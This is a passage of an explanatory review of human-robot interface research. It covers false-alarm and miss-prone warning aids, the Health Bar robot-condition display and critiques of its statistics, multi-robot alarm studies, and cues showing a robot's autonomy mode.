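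Participants were worse at telling failures from normal readings with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the miss-prone aid or no aid. They accepted 93% of its correct alarms, but also 35% of its false ones. False alarms also reduced reliance. When this aid was silent and nothing was wrong, its users did worse at the joystick task than people with a perfect aid, presumably because they kept checking the gauge. This contradicts the theory that each kind of error affects only one kind of dependence. Users of the miss-prone aid caught nearly all the failures it missed, but when it was silent and nothing was wrong, they reported a failure 18% of the time.

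*The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) describes a US Army study of a similar problem involving a robot. Twenty-four students acted as the gunner of a simulated armoured vehicle while also managing a ground robot and answering spoken questions. Depending on the run, they watched the robot's video, checked images it took along the way, or drove it by joystick. An aid signalled the direction of hostile targets on the screen or by vibrations at the waist. For half the students, it cued all ten targets in each run but also gave eight false alarms. For the other half, it gave no false alarms but cued only two of the ten.

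Students with the false-alarm-prone aid found an average of 66% of the hostile targets across the three robot tasks, although the aid had cued every one. In an earlier experiment with a perfect aid, Chen and Terrence found detection rates above 80%. Students with the miss-prone aid found 55% of the targets, although it had cued only 20%, so they must have been searching for themselves. They also spotted more of the neutral figures, which neither aid cued, than the other group did (49% compared with 36%).

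The better aid depended on how well the students said they could focus and switch their attention, in a 21-item questionnaire they answered before the runs. Those with high scores did better with the miss-prone aid, both at finding hostile targets and at the robot task, while those with low scores did better with the false-alarm-prone aid. Chen and Terrence suggest that people who find multitasking hard follow whatever cues they get, which works well until the aid misses something, while confident multitaskers disregard an aid that is often wrong. The two groups reported similar trust in the aid, so a trust questionnaire would not have distinguished them. With only about six people in each combination, the pattern needs testing with more people. People with better spatial ability also found more hostile targets.

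*Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of cockpit alerts, instead concludes that a high rate of false alarms can be justified because misses are costly. It found that pilots complied less as false alarms became more common, but did better at their other task. It reports good results with four false alarms for every miss.

The experiments show that the earlier cost calculation leaves out how often operators respond to alarms, though they don't show that one kind of error is always worse. The example's looser threshold produces 2.7 real alarms an hour and the strict one 2.1. If operators respond to every alarm under the strict threshold, they must respond to at least 78% of the real alarms under the looser one for it to do as well. Dixon and colleagues' participants managed that, but the busy pilots did not. In both Dixon and colleagues' study and the Army one, 56% of the false-alarm-prone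 aid's alarms were real, compared with 32% in the example.

According to Wickens and colleagues, such aids stop being useful below about 70% reliability. All the unreliable aids in these three experiments were below that level, so the results may exaggerate the harm from a better detector. Reliability also counts correct silences as well as correct alarms, which is why the example's detector is 90% reliable even though two-thirds of its alarms are false.

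### What amber means

An intermediate warning could avoid the need to choose a single threshold, but in the example it would usually appear when there is no danger. Suppose the bar turned amber at the 90% threshold and red at the strict one. Red would appear in 3.2 windows an hour and be right 65% of the time. Amber would appear in 5.2 windows an hour, of which only 0.6, or 12%, would be dangerous. That is more than twice the likelihood of danger in an average window.

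This may be why a participant in the Health Bar study did not know what to do about amber. Taking over at every amber would usually be unnecessary, but ignoring amber would mean missing the extra dangers it catches. The sensible response is to glance at the video, and designers could teach operators to do this. They could also sound the tone only for red. However, there is little evidence that the extra level helps. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* found no benefit from three levels of alert over two, though it calls for more research on alerts that show how likely a problem is.

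Gradual shading prevents flicker but makes the middle band harder to read. An operator cannot easily tell 0.68 from 0.72 by colour, so any instruction that depends on the exact boundary needs a number or a mark on the scale.

### Signals that do not depend on colour

Among people of European descent, about one man in 12 and one woman in 200 have some difficulty telling red from green. To some of them, green, amber and red look like similar shades of yellow or brown, so a gradual blend of the three is especially hard to read. Chen and Terrence asked about colour vision, but Ramesh and colleagues' background questionnaire, which covered experience with robots, games and AI, did not.

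The usual solution is redundant coding, showing the same information in more than one way. The Health Bar already displays its score as a number, but one participant first took it for a timer counting seconds, and participants recommended a percentage instead. Reading a number also takes attention away from the video. Position is quicker to take in. If the bar's length follows the score and fixed marks show 0.5 and 0.7, the operator can see which band the score is in without relying on colour. A symbol that changes shape, for example from a circle to a triangle to an octagon, would work on a display too small for a long bar.

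Participants also suggested making the bar blink or shake when health falls below a threshold. Either would be visible to colour-blind operators and could catch the eye of someone looking elsewhere. But blinking, like a tone, is either on or off. A score hovering around the threshold would repeatedly start and stop the blinking, whereas it would only slightly change gradual shading, so the bar would need a delay timer or hysteresis.

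## What operators do when they can see the robot's condition

Ramesh and colleagues built the Health Bar so that operators could tell at a glance when to take over. They expected it to reduce workload and improve the driving. When eight people tried it, they took over more of the driving when the robot was struggling, but they finished no sooner, reported the same workload and did worse at a second task. Experiments with other displays, some with several robots, have also found clearer effects on operators' behavior than on mission results.

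### The Health Bar experiment

Each participant drove a simulated Husky twice, once with the bar and once without it. The robot's map predated the obstacles in the arena, so its planned routes could run through them. Participants could let the robot drive itself between waypoints or steer it by joystick, and only they could switch between the two modes.

Throughout each run, participants also judged whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes on a second screen were the same. The team told them to put the robot first and keep it from failing, and said they were not being evaluated on the shapes. The team also explained that a robot with low health was more likely to fail, and that participants could use the health bar to decide when to switch. Everyone trained until they met a minimum driving standard, and the order of the two runs varied.

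The table gives the main averages. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the bar had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | With the bar | Without the bar | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unhealthy time driven by hand | 64.6% | 45.2% | 0.02 |
| Share of the whole run driven by hand | 49.1% | 39.8% | 0.00 |
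| Share of the run with health below 0.7 | 61.9% | 78.0% | 0.17 |
| Completion time | 174 s | 175 s | 0.96 |
| Second task, accuracy | 90.1% | 94.6% | 0.02 |
| Second task, pairs answered | 20.6 | 23.6 | 0.1 |
| NASA-TLX, mental demand (out of 100) | 80.6 | 80.0 | 0.8 |

None of the other five NASA-TLX scales changed significantly either.

The first row is the main finding, but it is easy to misread. It is a share of the time for which the robot was unhealthy, meaning that its score was below 0.7. It therefore depends on how long the robot was unhealthy as well as on how long people drove. Multiplying the averages gives a rough picture of how each run divided up:

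| Part of the run | With the bar | Without the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Robot unhealthy, operator driving | 40% | 35% |
| Robot unhealthy, robot driving | 22% | 43% |
| Robot healthy, operator driving | 9% | 5% |
| Robot healthy, robot driving | 29% | 17% |

Operators with the bar drove an unhealthy robot for only slightly more of the run, but they left an unhealthy robot to itself for about half as long. Even if they had driven an unhealthy robot for the same 35% of the run as operators without the bar, the share of unhealthy time they spent driving would have risen from 45% to 57%, because the robot was unhealthy for less of the run.

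Operators may have used the bar to step in early and fix problems that would otherwise have lasted longer, or the arena where they used it may have been easier. Everyone used the bar in one arena and the plain display in the other, so any difference between the arenas would look like a difference between the displays. Varying the order of the runs doesn't fix this. The nearly identical completion times suggest that the arenas were about equally hard overall, though one could still have had more rough ground or more noise. Giving half the participants the bar in the other arena would have separated the effect of the display from that of the arena.

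If the effect is real, it shows that people followed the advice they had received about the bar. That is notable because the busy pilots in Wickens and colleagues' experiment often failed to act on an unreliable alarm. But following the bar only helps if the human is the better driver at that moment, and the equal completion times don't suggest that the human was. Ramesh and colleagues did not report how many robots failed, although they had asked participants to prevent failures.

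The fall in accuracy on the second task surprised the team, who had expected the bar to free up attention. They suggest that the bar gave operators one more thing to look at. But operators with the bar also spent more time steering with the joystick, which leaves less attention for comparing shapes. Comparing accuracy only while the robot was driving itself would help to separate the effect of reading the bar from the effect of steering.

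### Problems with the statistics

The results table in Ramesh and colleagues' paper gives a "T-score" of 2.36 for all 13 comparisons. A t statistic is the average difference divided by its uncertainty, so it should vary from measure to measure, and the same value cannot produce p-values ranging from 0.00 to 0.96. Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution* lists 2.365 as the value that t must exceed for significance with 7 degrees of freedom, which is the number for eight pairs of scores. The team seems to have copied this cut-off into the table instead of the actual results, an easy mistake because spreadsheet programs often print the two close together.

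The p-values do vary, so they are probably genuine and can be used to estimate confidence intervals. A p of 0.02 implies a t of about 3.0. The 95% confidence interval for the first row of the table is then roughly 4 to 35 percentage points, so the bar's effect on manual driving could be slight or very large. For unhealthy time, the interval runs from a fall of about 41 points to a rise of about 9. The team attributes the fall from 78% to 62% to the extra manual driving and concludes that the bar reduces the overall risk of failure, but the data are too weak to support this.

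The paper is also inconsistent about how much people drove by hand overall. The table has p = 0.00, but the text reports no significant difference. The average rise was only 9 points, and individuals differed by far more than that, so p could be that low only if nearly everyone increased their manual driving by a similar amount. Their scores in the two runs would need a correlation of about 0.95. This is possible, and if it happened, the rise in manual driving is the most reliable result in the study.

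The figures for the second task are also slightly inconsistent. If the response times are in milliseconds, people with the bar spent 10.6 seconds on each of 20.6 pairs, or about 219 seconds in total, but the run lasted only 174 seconds. A simulator running slower than real time would explain the difference.

Finally, making 13 comparisons raises the probability that at least one p-value will be low by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* accounts for this by dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.004 here, so the two results with p = 0.02 are not significant after correction. A pilot with eight participants could hardly have produced firm conclusions, and Ramesh and colleagues say its results need checking with a larger group.

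### What the participants thought

Most participants preferred the display with the bar. One said that without it they had to "actively use" their brain to notice when the robot needed help. These responses don't fit well with the unchanged workload scores, but people may like a display that saves them one kind of effort even if it adds another.

The participant who found amber confusing thought that red and green clearly showed which autonomy mode was better. They seem to have read the bar as advice about who should drive, although it only shows how well the robot is doing. Read as advice, amber favors neither mode, which would explain the confusion.

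People with little experience of operating robots said they responded to the colours more than experienced operators did. Experienced operators wanted more information before deciding. Ramesh and colleagues also showed all eight participants pictures of three health bars, from plain to detailed, and asked how easy each made it to understand when and why to switch. On when to switch, four people rated the plain bar highest, and the other four gave the detailed bar their top rating, in some cases tied with the plain one. The bar with medium detail did worst. On why to switch, six people's ratings rose or held steady as the detail increased. A plain signal may therefore be enough to prompt a switch, but an operator who wants to know the reason needs more detail.

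People who operated remote-controlled vehicles more often found the plain bar less helpful for deciding when to switch, with a correlation of −0.87. The team takes this as evidence that novices prefer simpler displays. But four background questions and six ratings give 24 possible correlations, and at least one would usually have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The lowest p-value the team reports is 0.003, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.002. The difference between novices and experts is plausible, but eight people are too few to establish it.

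### Warnings about the robot's surroundings

In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) gave operators scores from 0 to 1 for three features of the scene. A higher score meant more signs of human activity (such as scattered belongings), more radiation, or more noise in the robot's laser scanner. Only laser noise directly affects how well the robot can navigate, so the study is partly about cues to the robot's condition and partly about clues to where victims might be.

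Participants had five minutes to search a simulated disaster site with a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, and bring it to an endpoint. The robot followed a set route unless they switched to teleoperation. One victim was on the route, near some belongings, and another was off it behind obstacles. Participants also compared pairs of three-dimensional shapes throughout, and the team told them all the tasks mattered equally. Each person did one run with the scores and one without. The display without the scores still showed a radiation reading.

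The team recruited 16 people and analysed data from 14. They excluded one who did not follow the instructions and another who never used the autonomous mode because, she said, she had "zero trust in any robot system". The results therefore apply to people willing to let a robot drive at least some of the time.

When the scores were displayed, operators switched mode sooner after the situation changed (p = 0.040), reported less workload on the NASA-TLX (p = 0.007), and trusted their own understanding of the situation more (p = 0.031). The other nine measures showed no significant difference, including accuracy on the shapes, the number of mode switches and the number of victims found.

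The faster switching may have been due mostly to a warning sound rather than the scores themselves. The system played the sound for three seconds whenever a score rose, and the plain display had no such sound. An operator looking at the shapes could hear that something had changed without reading anything. However, some people waited for the sound to finish before they switched. Ruan and colleagues suggest that vibrating the joystick might work better.

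The experimenters had also advised participants to switch to teleoperation when the situation changed, for example when belongings appeared. The response time therefore measures how quickly people noticed the event and followed this advice, not whether switching was the right decision each time.

As in the Health Bar study, each display had its own arena. When Ruan and colleagues asked which arena was harder, six participants chose the one without the scores, three chose the one with them, and five saw no difference. The team finds this reassuring and points out that missing information can itself make an arena seem harder. But one would expect the same answers if the arena with the scores really was a little easier.

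None of the 12 tests passes a Bonferroni correction, which would require a p-value below 0.0042. Ruan and colleagues did not apply the correction because the study was exploratory. The correction is strict, and the scores and sound together probably did change something. If they had no effect and the 12 tests were independent, three or more would be significant without the correction in only about 2% of studies. The true figure is higher because the measures overlap. The study cannot reliably show which of the three effects is real.

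The number of victims found is weak evidence of whether the scores helped. The reported statistics fit only one pattern, in which 11 people found the same number in both runs and three found more with the scores. This test can never give a significant result when only three people differ, even if all three improve, and with only two victims in each arena there was little room for improvement. Ruan and colleagues call the result a trend that might become significant with more participants. The statistics for reaching the endpoint imply that nine people managed it in only one of their two runs, six with one display and three with the other, which could easily happen by chance.

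Ruan and colleagues also compared trust in the robot with the amount of manual driving. People with little trust mostly left the robot in autonomous mode when they couldn't see the scores, which seems odd, but mostly drove it themselves when they could. The team suggests that people who distrust a robot still need to understand its surroundings before they feel able to drive it. However, the paper's abstract links the extra manual driving to people with high trust, so this result needs checking.

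### Why a sound may help more than a gauge

Workload stayed the same with the Health Bar in one study and fell with the scores in the other. The sound that came with the scores is a likely reason, because a sound lets the operator stop checking. The operator has to keep looking at a gauge, so it saves effort only if reading it is easier than judging the robot from the video.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) supports this explanation. Participants in its study supervised a physical robot while they classified objects. They found it hard to divide their attention, and watching several panels added to their workload. They decided when to step in mainly from what they could see the robot doing, such as stopping, slowing down or going back over ground it had explored. They found alerts most useful as a reminder to return to the robot when they were busy with the objects.

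An operator watching the video may learn little from a health bar, because a robot that has stopped moving is obviously in trouble. The bar could be much more informative to an operator who is talking on the radio, but it is silent and sits beside the video, so it does nothing to attract attention. This may be why participants in the Health Bar study asked for sounds or blinking.

The same study compared alerts timed by a fixed threshold with alerts timed by a learned policy for requesting help. The learned policy mostly sent alerts when the robot was unlikely to recover by itself. It produced fewer alerts, lower workload and better overall performance than the threshold. The timing of an alert should therefore take into account the robot's chance of recovery as well as its present condition. The Husky whose health dipped while it planned a new route, for example, recovered without needing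 an operator.

### Several robots at once

An operator with six robots cannot watch every video feed closely, so condition cues also have to show which robot needs attention. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues compared two ways of showing this in a simulated office building. Thirty people each did three 15-minute sessions, searching for victims with six robots. At set points, a robot got into difficulty and stopped until the operator drove it to its next waypoint. In one session, a panel showed the state of every robot, with green for normal, yellow for trouble and white for manual control. In another, the system showed one alarm at a time, in order of arrival. The third had no alarms.

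With the full panel, faulty robots spent 933 seconds per session waiting for the operator to select them, compared with 1,210 seconds without alarms. Operators also selected a robot sooner after a victim came into its view. When alarms were shown one at a time, faulty robots waited 1,120 seconds, which was not clearly better than with no alarms. But the faster responses did not lead to more victims found or more ground covered, and workload did not change.

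After selecting the robot, operators with the full panel took 17.6 seconds to mark the victim on the map, compared with 14.9 seconds for those without alarms. Lewis and colleagues use this time as a sign of situation awareness, because the operator has to work out where the robot is and which way it is facing. Their summary table reverses the result, so it is unclear which version is correct. If the text is right, operators with the full panel selected robots sooner but had a poorer idea of the robots' surroundings.

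Lewis and colleagues then ran a second experiment with another 30 people, eight robots and four kinds of failure, some slower to fix than others. They compared the full panel with two systems that chose the robot for the operator. One presented failures in order of arrival and the other put the quickest repair first, which in theory clears the most failures.

| Average per session | Full panel | Quickest repair first | Order of arrival |
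|---|---|---|---|
| Failures fixed | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims seen by a camera but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False or duplicate victim marks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Operators with the full panel fixed the most robots but overlooked the most victims, even though the experimenters had told them finding victims was the main task. They also reported more frustration. A panel full of yellow tiles may draw people towards repairs at the expense of the search. Restricting the alarms reduced this problem but led to fewer repairs, and presenting them in the theoretically best order worked no better than letting operators choose. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people work less efficiently when they cannot choose what to do next, or that the system's choice conflicted with the operators' own plans.

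In the final experiment of the 2025 thesis, Ramesh tested an interface that used several kinds of sensory cue to help an operator triage robots, or rank them by need. The abstract reports significantly better task performance and a lower overall risk of failure, with no increase in workload. Participants also found the system easier to use, more transparent and more trustworthy. Their personality, trust and understanding of the system affected how well they did.

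These claims go well beyond the results of the Health Bar pilot, but the abstract gives no sample size or effect sizes. The claim about risk also needs care, because the pilot team measured risk by how long the robot spent with low health. If the thesis uses the same measure, the same health score is used both to direct operators to a robot and to judge whether they helped. Better task performance would be more convincing evidence. Cues plausibly help more with several robots than with one, because an operator can see when a single robot is stuck.

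### The Aalborg experiment

*Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at Aalborg University that tested whether warnings matter more when there are more robots. People watched three or six simulated robots follow set routes on a map, with a list of the robots beside it. In half the runs, an orange icon appeared in the list when a robot left its route. In the other half, people had to spot this on the map. In every run, a red icon marked any robot that had stopped completely.

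Every five seconds, one robot turned 15 degrees off its route. After six seconds it either found its own way back or stopped, unless the participant redirected it first. A robot earned 10 points a second on its route, 5 when off it and none when stopped. The team recruited 22 people, mostly students, and analysed 21, leaving out one who chose to watch without intervening. Each person did all four combinations in varying order, for two and a half minutes each.

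The table shows the average difference that the warnings made. The p-values already include a Bonferroni correction.

| Effect of the warnings | Three robots | Six robots |
|---|---|---|
| Time to redirect a robot | 1.0 s shorter (p = 0.020) | 2.1 s shorter (p < 0.001) |
| Total time off route | 8.7 s less (p = 0.53) | 19.7 s less (p = 0.004) |
| Complete stops | 0.5 fewer (p = 1.0) | 1.5 fewer (p = 0.016) |
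| Points | 61 more (p = 0.36) | 172 more (p < 0.001) |

With three robots, participants could find the stray one on the map almost as quickly as in the list. With six robots, the warnings saved two of the six seconds available, enough to prevent some stops. The gain in points was small compared with the 9,000 that six robots would earn in a run if they never left their routes. Participants also rated the task less demanding with warnings.

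This is better evidence about outcomes than the single-robot studies, because a stopped robot is a failure regardless of its health score. However, the warnings were unrealistically accurate, since they appeared every time a robot left its route and at no other time.

In interviews afterwards, more than half the participants said that when they had warnings, they used the map mainly to steer robots back and no longer to watch them. Some had scanned the map at first but switched to the list when they realised it was easier. One described dealing with a warning, returning to the list and finding that another robot had already gone astray. Bahodi and colleagues worry that people reacted to one event after another and lost their overview of all the robots.

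With perfect warnings, this strategy does no harm and may be the sensible choice. It would be risky with real software, which misses some problems. A robot in undetected trouble would keep its normal icon in the list, and an operator who had stopped looking at the map would probably not notice. The experiment could not measure this risk because its warnings missed no problems. It also did not test situation awareness directly, so the evidence that operators lost their overview comes from what participants said. Five participants suggested showing the warnings on the map, which would at least keep operators looking at the robots.

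*A comparison of audible visual and multi modal communication* (2024) tested awareness more directly. In the study, 50 people supervised a simulated team of robots and responded to their requests. The researchers measured response speed and questioned people about the situation. Awareness depended on how the robots signalled, especially when each person supervised more robots, and combining sight and sound helped people maintain it. Better signal design may therefore prevent some loss of awareness.

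Seventeen of the 21 Aalborg participants also said they tried to redirect stray robots themselves without waiting to see whether the robots would recover. They could not tell which ones would, and waiting lost them points. One participant suggested displaying the chance that a robot would recover on its own. The learned alert policy used much the same information. Displaying it would help with amber too, since an operator could safely ignore a robot that was likely to recover.

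### Why better outcomes are hard to show

Operators in these experiments clearly used information about a robot's condition, responding sooner and giving more of their attention to robots in trouble. It is much less clear that missions went better as a result. With one robot, neither the Health Bar nor the scores for the surroundings measurably improved the mission. With several robots, warnings prevented some stops in the Aalborg study, but operators in Lewis and colleagues' study found no more victims despite reaching faulty robots sooner.

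One reason is that serious failures are too rare to study with a few people. In the harder trials with a real Husky in 2022, the robot failed to finish about one run in five. If runs with a plain display failed at that rate and a condition cue halved it, an experiment would need about 200 runs with each display for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Eight people doing one run with each display would be expected to have one or two failures without the cue and about one with it. The Health Bar pilot could therefore have found no effect even if its cue prevented half of all failures.

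Experimenters can get around this by making faults frequent, as Bahodi and colleagues did with about 30 in each run. But frequent faults keep people alert and reward them for watching the warnings constantly. A search robot may drive for many minutes before anything goes wrong, and by then its operator may have stopped looking at the display. Runs in the Health Bar, indicator and Aalborg experiments lasted two and a half to five minutes, which is too short to show whether operators would still respond to a cue after a long period without faults.

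## Showing which autonomy mode is active

A robot operator needs to notice which mode is active before touching the joystick, because the same movement can have different effects in different modes. Suppose the operator of a search robot looks back at the screen after a radio call and pushes the joystick forward. In teleoperation, the robot moves. If the robot is still driving itself, the push may do nothing or may cancel the route, depending on the design. A health bar doesn't show which mode is active, because a robot can be in good or bad condition in either one.

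Steinfeld (2004) interviewed experts at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute for *Interface lessons for fully and semi-autonomous mobile robots* and sorted their advice into seven topics, including "status and state".

The simplest mode cue is a word on the screen, such as AUTO or MANUAL. An icon takes less space. *Mixed Reality Teleoperation Assistance for Direct Control of Humanoids* (Penco, Momose and colleagues, 2024) uses a small picture of a robot that is green when the autonomy is engaged and white when it is not. Designers can also colour the whole screen, draw the cue over the video (an *augmented-reality* overlay), or put lights on the robot's body. They can also build the cue into a control, so that a mode lasts only while the operator holds down a pedal or button.

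### How mode cues differ

*The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton, 1992) compares mode cues on five points: which sense they use, whether people can read them before acting, whether they last as long as the mode, whether people can ignore them, and whether the user or the system keeps them going. The table applies these points to the cues above and to two kinds of sound.

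| Mode cue | Sense | Available before acting | Lasts as long as the mode | Easy to ignore | Maintained by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, icon or overlay | Sight | Yes | Yes | Yes | System |
| Coloured screen | Sight | Yes | Yes | Yes, by looking elsewhere | System |
| Light on the robot | Sight | Yes, if in view | Yes | Yes | System |
| Sound with each keystroke | Hearing | No | No | No | System |
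| Continuous tone | Hearing | Yes | Yes | No | System |
| Held pedal or button | Touch and muscle tension | Yes | Yes | No | User |

Sellen and colleagues expected cues to work best when they last, are hard to ignore and depend on the user's own effort. A pedal that the user holds down meets all three conditions, while a label meets only the first.

### The foot pedal experiments

One test used the text editor vi, in which the same keys type letters or move the cursor, depending on the mode. Someone who presses *h* to move left while in typing mode types an *h* instead.

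Twelve people who knew vi well and twelve who had never used it worked through a text of about 190 words, typing a set string after each of the 75 words in capitals. Every few seconds, a second computer beeped until they clicked on a number, so they repeatedly had to return to the editor and work out which mode it was in. Each person did the task in four ways, changing mode either with keys or by holding down a pedal while they typed, with a screen that either stayed white or turned dark pink in typing mode.

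Both cues significantly reduced mode errors, but the pedal explained 11 to 16% of the variance in the number of errors and the pink screen only 4 to 5%. The higher figure in each range includes as errors the times experts pressed Escape when they were already in navigation mode, which they often did just to make sure. People with the pedal also resumed editing sooner after an interruption, while the pink screen made no significant difference.

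Once the experts had the pedal, the pink screen gave them no further benefit. It still helped the novices, who often looked at the screen deliberately to check the mode. The experts were probably less careful because they could correct a mistake quickly, which someone driving a robot near a drop cannot rely on doing.

The percentages don't prove that touch is better than sight in general. Sellen and colleagues point out that the size of each effect depends on the particular cues they chose, and that a flashing screen might have done better. The pedal also combined the advantages of using an otherwise idle foot, leaving the eyes free for the text, and taking effort to hold.

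A second experiment isolated the effect of holding the pedal down. Fifteen expert vi users tried the keys, the held pedal and a *latching* pedal, which changed the mode with one press and changed it back with the next. The screen stayed white throughout. When extra Escape presses were not counted as errors, the latching pedal was no better than the keys, while the held pedal produced significantly fewer errors than either. When they were counted, the latching pedal was better than the keys, but the held pedal was better than both. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from holding the pedal down, and little from using a foot.

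However, people mistimed the held pedal more often, pressing a key a fraction of a second before they moved the pedal. This happened 18 times with the held pedal and twice with the latching one. Sellen and colleagues did not count these slips as mode errors, because the person knew which mode they wanted and only mistimed the change. In a text editor, such a slip produces a stray letter, but a mistimed joystick push could make a robot lurch.

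Sound can also help show which mode is active. Sellen and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Monk in which every keystroke made a sound that depended on the mode. This cut mode errors by a third. Monk argued that sound works well for this because people don't look at the display all the time. A keystroke sound comes too late to prevent the first wrong keystroke, but it can prevent the second, and it reminds people of the mode while they are typing correctly. A continuous tone that differed between modes would give the information earlier, but it would be hard to tolerate for a whole shift, especially next to a radio.

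### When the robot can change mode by itself

In the pedal experiments, the user made every mode change, about 150 per run. A robot operator may switch modes only a few times in a mission, and on some robots the software can also switch them.

A held control becomes misleading if the software can override it. Suppose the operator is holding down a pedal to drive manually, and the robot takes over to avoid a collision. The pedal feels the same even though the robot is now driving itself, whereas a screen label would have changed. To ensure that the pedal always matches the active mode, the software could be limited to stopping the robot, with the operator making all mode changes through the pedal. However, this would rule out many of the robot-initiated switches that make variable autonomy attractive.

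The designer also has to decide which mode should require the operator to hold down a control. Sellen and colleagues recommend held controls for short, frequent departures from the main task, because holding gets tiring. On a search robot that mostly drives itself, the operator would therefore hold the control during teleoperation. But letting go by accident would switch the robot to driving itself, possibly in the middle of rubble. A safer design would stop the robot when the operator lets go and require a separate command before it drives itself.

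Penco and colleagues instead require the operator to hold a joystick forward for as long as the robot moves autonomously. Their humanoid robot, Nadia, detects the start of an operator's movement, such as reaching for a door handle, and plans the rest. The operator checks a preview of the plan before using the joystick to carry it out, and can pause the robot by letting the joystick return to the centre. Holding the joystick makes it hard to forget that the autonomy is on, but it also occupies one hand. The method therefore suits a short task, such as opening a door in 40 seconds, better than a longer one, such as walking down a long corridor.

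Even here, the operator can't tell from the held control alone whether the assistance is on. It switches itself off when the task is complete, and the operator may still be tilting the joystick. A progress bar shows when the task is nearly complete, and the icon turns white when the assistance switches off.

Eight members of Penco and colleagues' institute tried the system on a door. With the assistance, they opened it every time, in about 40 seconds. Without it, experts succeeded in 75% of attempts and novices in 58%, and both took about twice as long. These results show that the assistance works, but not whether the icon or the held joystick helped, because nobody used the assistance without them.

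Sellen and colleagues proposed an experiment in which the system presses on the user's arm in one of the modes. This might combine the two approaches, because the software could update a physical cue when it changed the mode. The experiment would test whether the pedal's benefit depends on the user's own effort. If it does, pressure from a machine may work no better than a coloured screen.

### Cues drawn over the robot's video

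An operator looks mostly at the video, so a cue drawn over it is easier to notice than one beside it, but can also get in the way. Unni Krishnan, Lin and Li studied this trade-off at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in 2023 in *Human Preferred Augmented Reality Visual Cues for Remote Robot Manipulation Assistance*. They had 18 people use a remote robot arm, at four levels of autonomy, to move an object round an obstacle and into a container.

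Participants could choose among three mode cues: a small blue light, the word "AUTO", or thick blue bars down both sides of the video. They also chose cues for other purposes, such as arrows to guide their own movements, outlines of obstacles, and a line showing the robot's intended path. The table gives their final choice of mode cue and their ranking of the three most useful kinds of cue.

| Level of autonomy | Who does the work | Favoured mode cue | Most useful kinds of cue |
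|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The operator | None needed | Motion guidance, obstacles, target |
| Assisted | The operator, with software constraining the movement | Small light (half of participants) | Motion guidance, active mode, robot's intent |
| Shared | The operator makes the large movements, and the robot avoids obstacles and handles the object | Blue bars (17 of 18) | Active mode, motion guidance, robot's intent |
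| Supervisory | The robot | "AUTO" (13 of 18) | Robot's intent, active mode, target |

As autonomy rose, people cared less about how to move the arm and more about what the robot was going to do. They also no longer wanted cues for work the robot had taken over. In supervisory control, for example, 15 of the 18 people wanted no obstacle display.

Demand for a conspicuous mode cue, however, peaked at shared control, where the robot takes over near an obstacle or target and then gives control back. Participants wanted to know when to resume control. In supervisory control, the robot did the whole task, so they had less to keep track of and a one-word cue was enough. This suggests matching the size of a mode cue to how often control switches between operator and robot, rather than to how much the robot does.

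These are preferences, however, and Unni Krishnan and colleagues did not count mode errors. The preferences also changed during the study. After watching video demonstrations, few participants chose the bars for shared control. Participants next tried their own selection, had a chance to change it, and then had to use a set recommended by five people with at least 100 hours' experience. They made their final choice after that, and it mostly matched the recommendation. Perhaps they found the bars more useful after trying them. But everyone tried the recommended set last, when they had the most practice, and some may have deferred to the experts.

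The study reports lower workload with the recommended set in shared control, based on the size of people's pupils, which tend to widen under stress. Pupils also shrink in bright light, so the two thick blue bars could have affected this measure by changing the brightness of the screen. The recommended set also differed from some people's own choices in other ways, so the improvement can't be credited to the mode cue alone.

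A better test would give operators a demanding second task and count how often they act as if the robot were in a different mode. *I'm Not in the Mode to Help* (2020), a NASA-funded project, did part of this. It developed displays that signalled a robot's current level of autonomy through more than one sense, and tested them under high workload. The published abstract gives no results.

### Lights on the robot's body

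Lights on a robot mainly serve the people around it. The search robot's operator sees through the robot's camera, which normally doesn't show the robot's body, so a coloured lamp on top would not help the operator. The lamp could be very useful to a rescuer standing beside the robot, who may want to know whether a person or a program is about to move it.

Engineered Arts, a robot maker, documents lights on a robot's head that show which mode is active. They turn orange in manual mode and cyan when a remote operator takes control. But they also turn green during startup, white when the robot is active and red when it is stopped, and three more colours indicate kinds of conversation. Visitors can't be expected to learn eight colours as staff can, and people with red-green colour blindness would have trouble with several of them.

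*Human-Robot Communication*, a paper on using lights to show a robot's operating state, gives three reasons to use them: they attract attention, people can see them from a distance, and everyone is used to them. Most experiments with body lights, though, concern what the robot is doing rather than who is in control. *Enhancing human understanding of a mobile robot's state and actions*, for example, describes an online study of whether three light animations, each in three scenarios, affected people's understanding of CoBot, an indoor service robot. Such a study can show whether people interpret a light correctly when they are paying attention to it, but not whether they would notice it while busy with something else.

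*How can simple lights be used in low DOF factory robots* started from a survey of employees at Clearpath, the maker of the Husky. Based on the survey, the project added signals for "blocked" and "idle", and tested three styles of light with users: car-like indicators, a light sweeping from back to front, and a slow pulse. The two new signals are well chosen, because blocked and idle robots both stand still, so a worker can't tell from their movement which one needs help. Autonomy modes present the same problem, since a robot at rest looks the same whoever is controlling it.

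### A correct display that goes unread

All the visual cues described so far depend on the operator looking at them. The best evidence on whether people do comes from airliners. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reports that a typical airliner has about 25 autopilot and engine-control modes. A strip of text on each pilot's main display, called the *flight mode annunciator*, shows which are active. When a mode changes, a green box appears briefly around the new name. Even so, Boeing's research found that pilots miss 30 to 40% of these changes.

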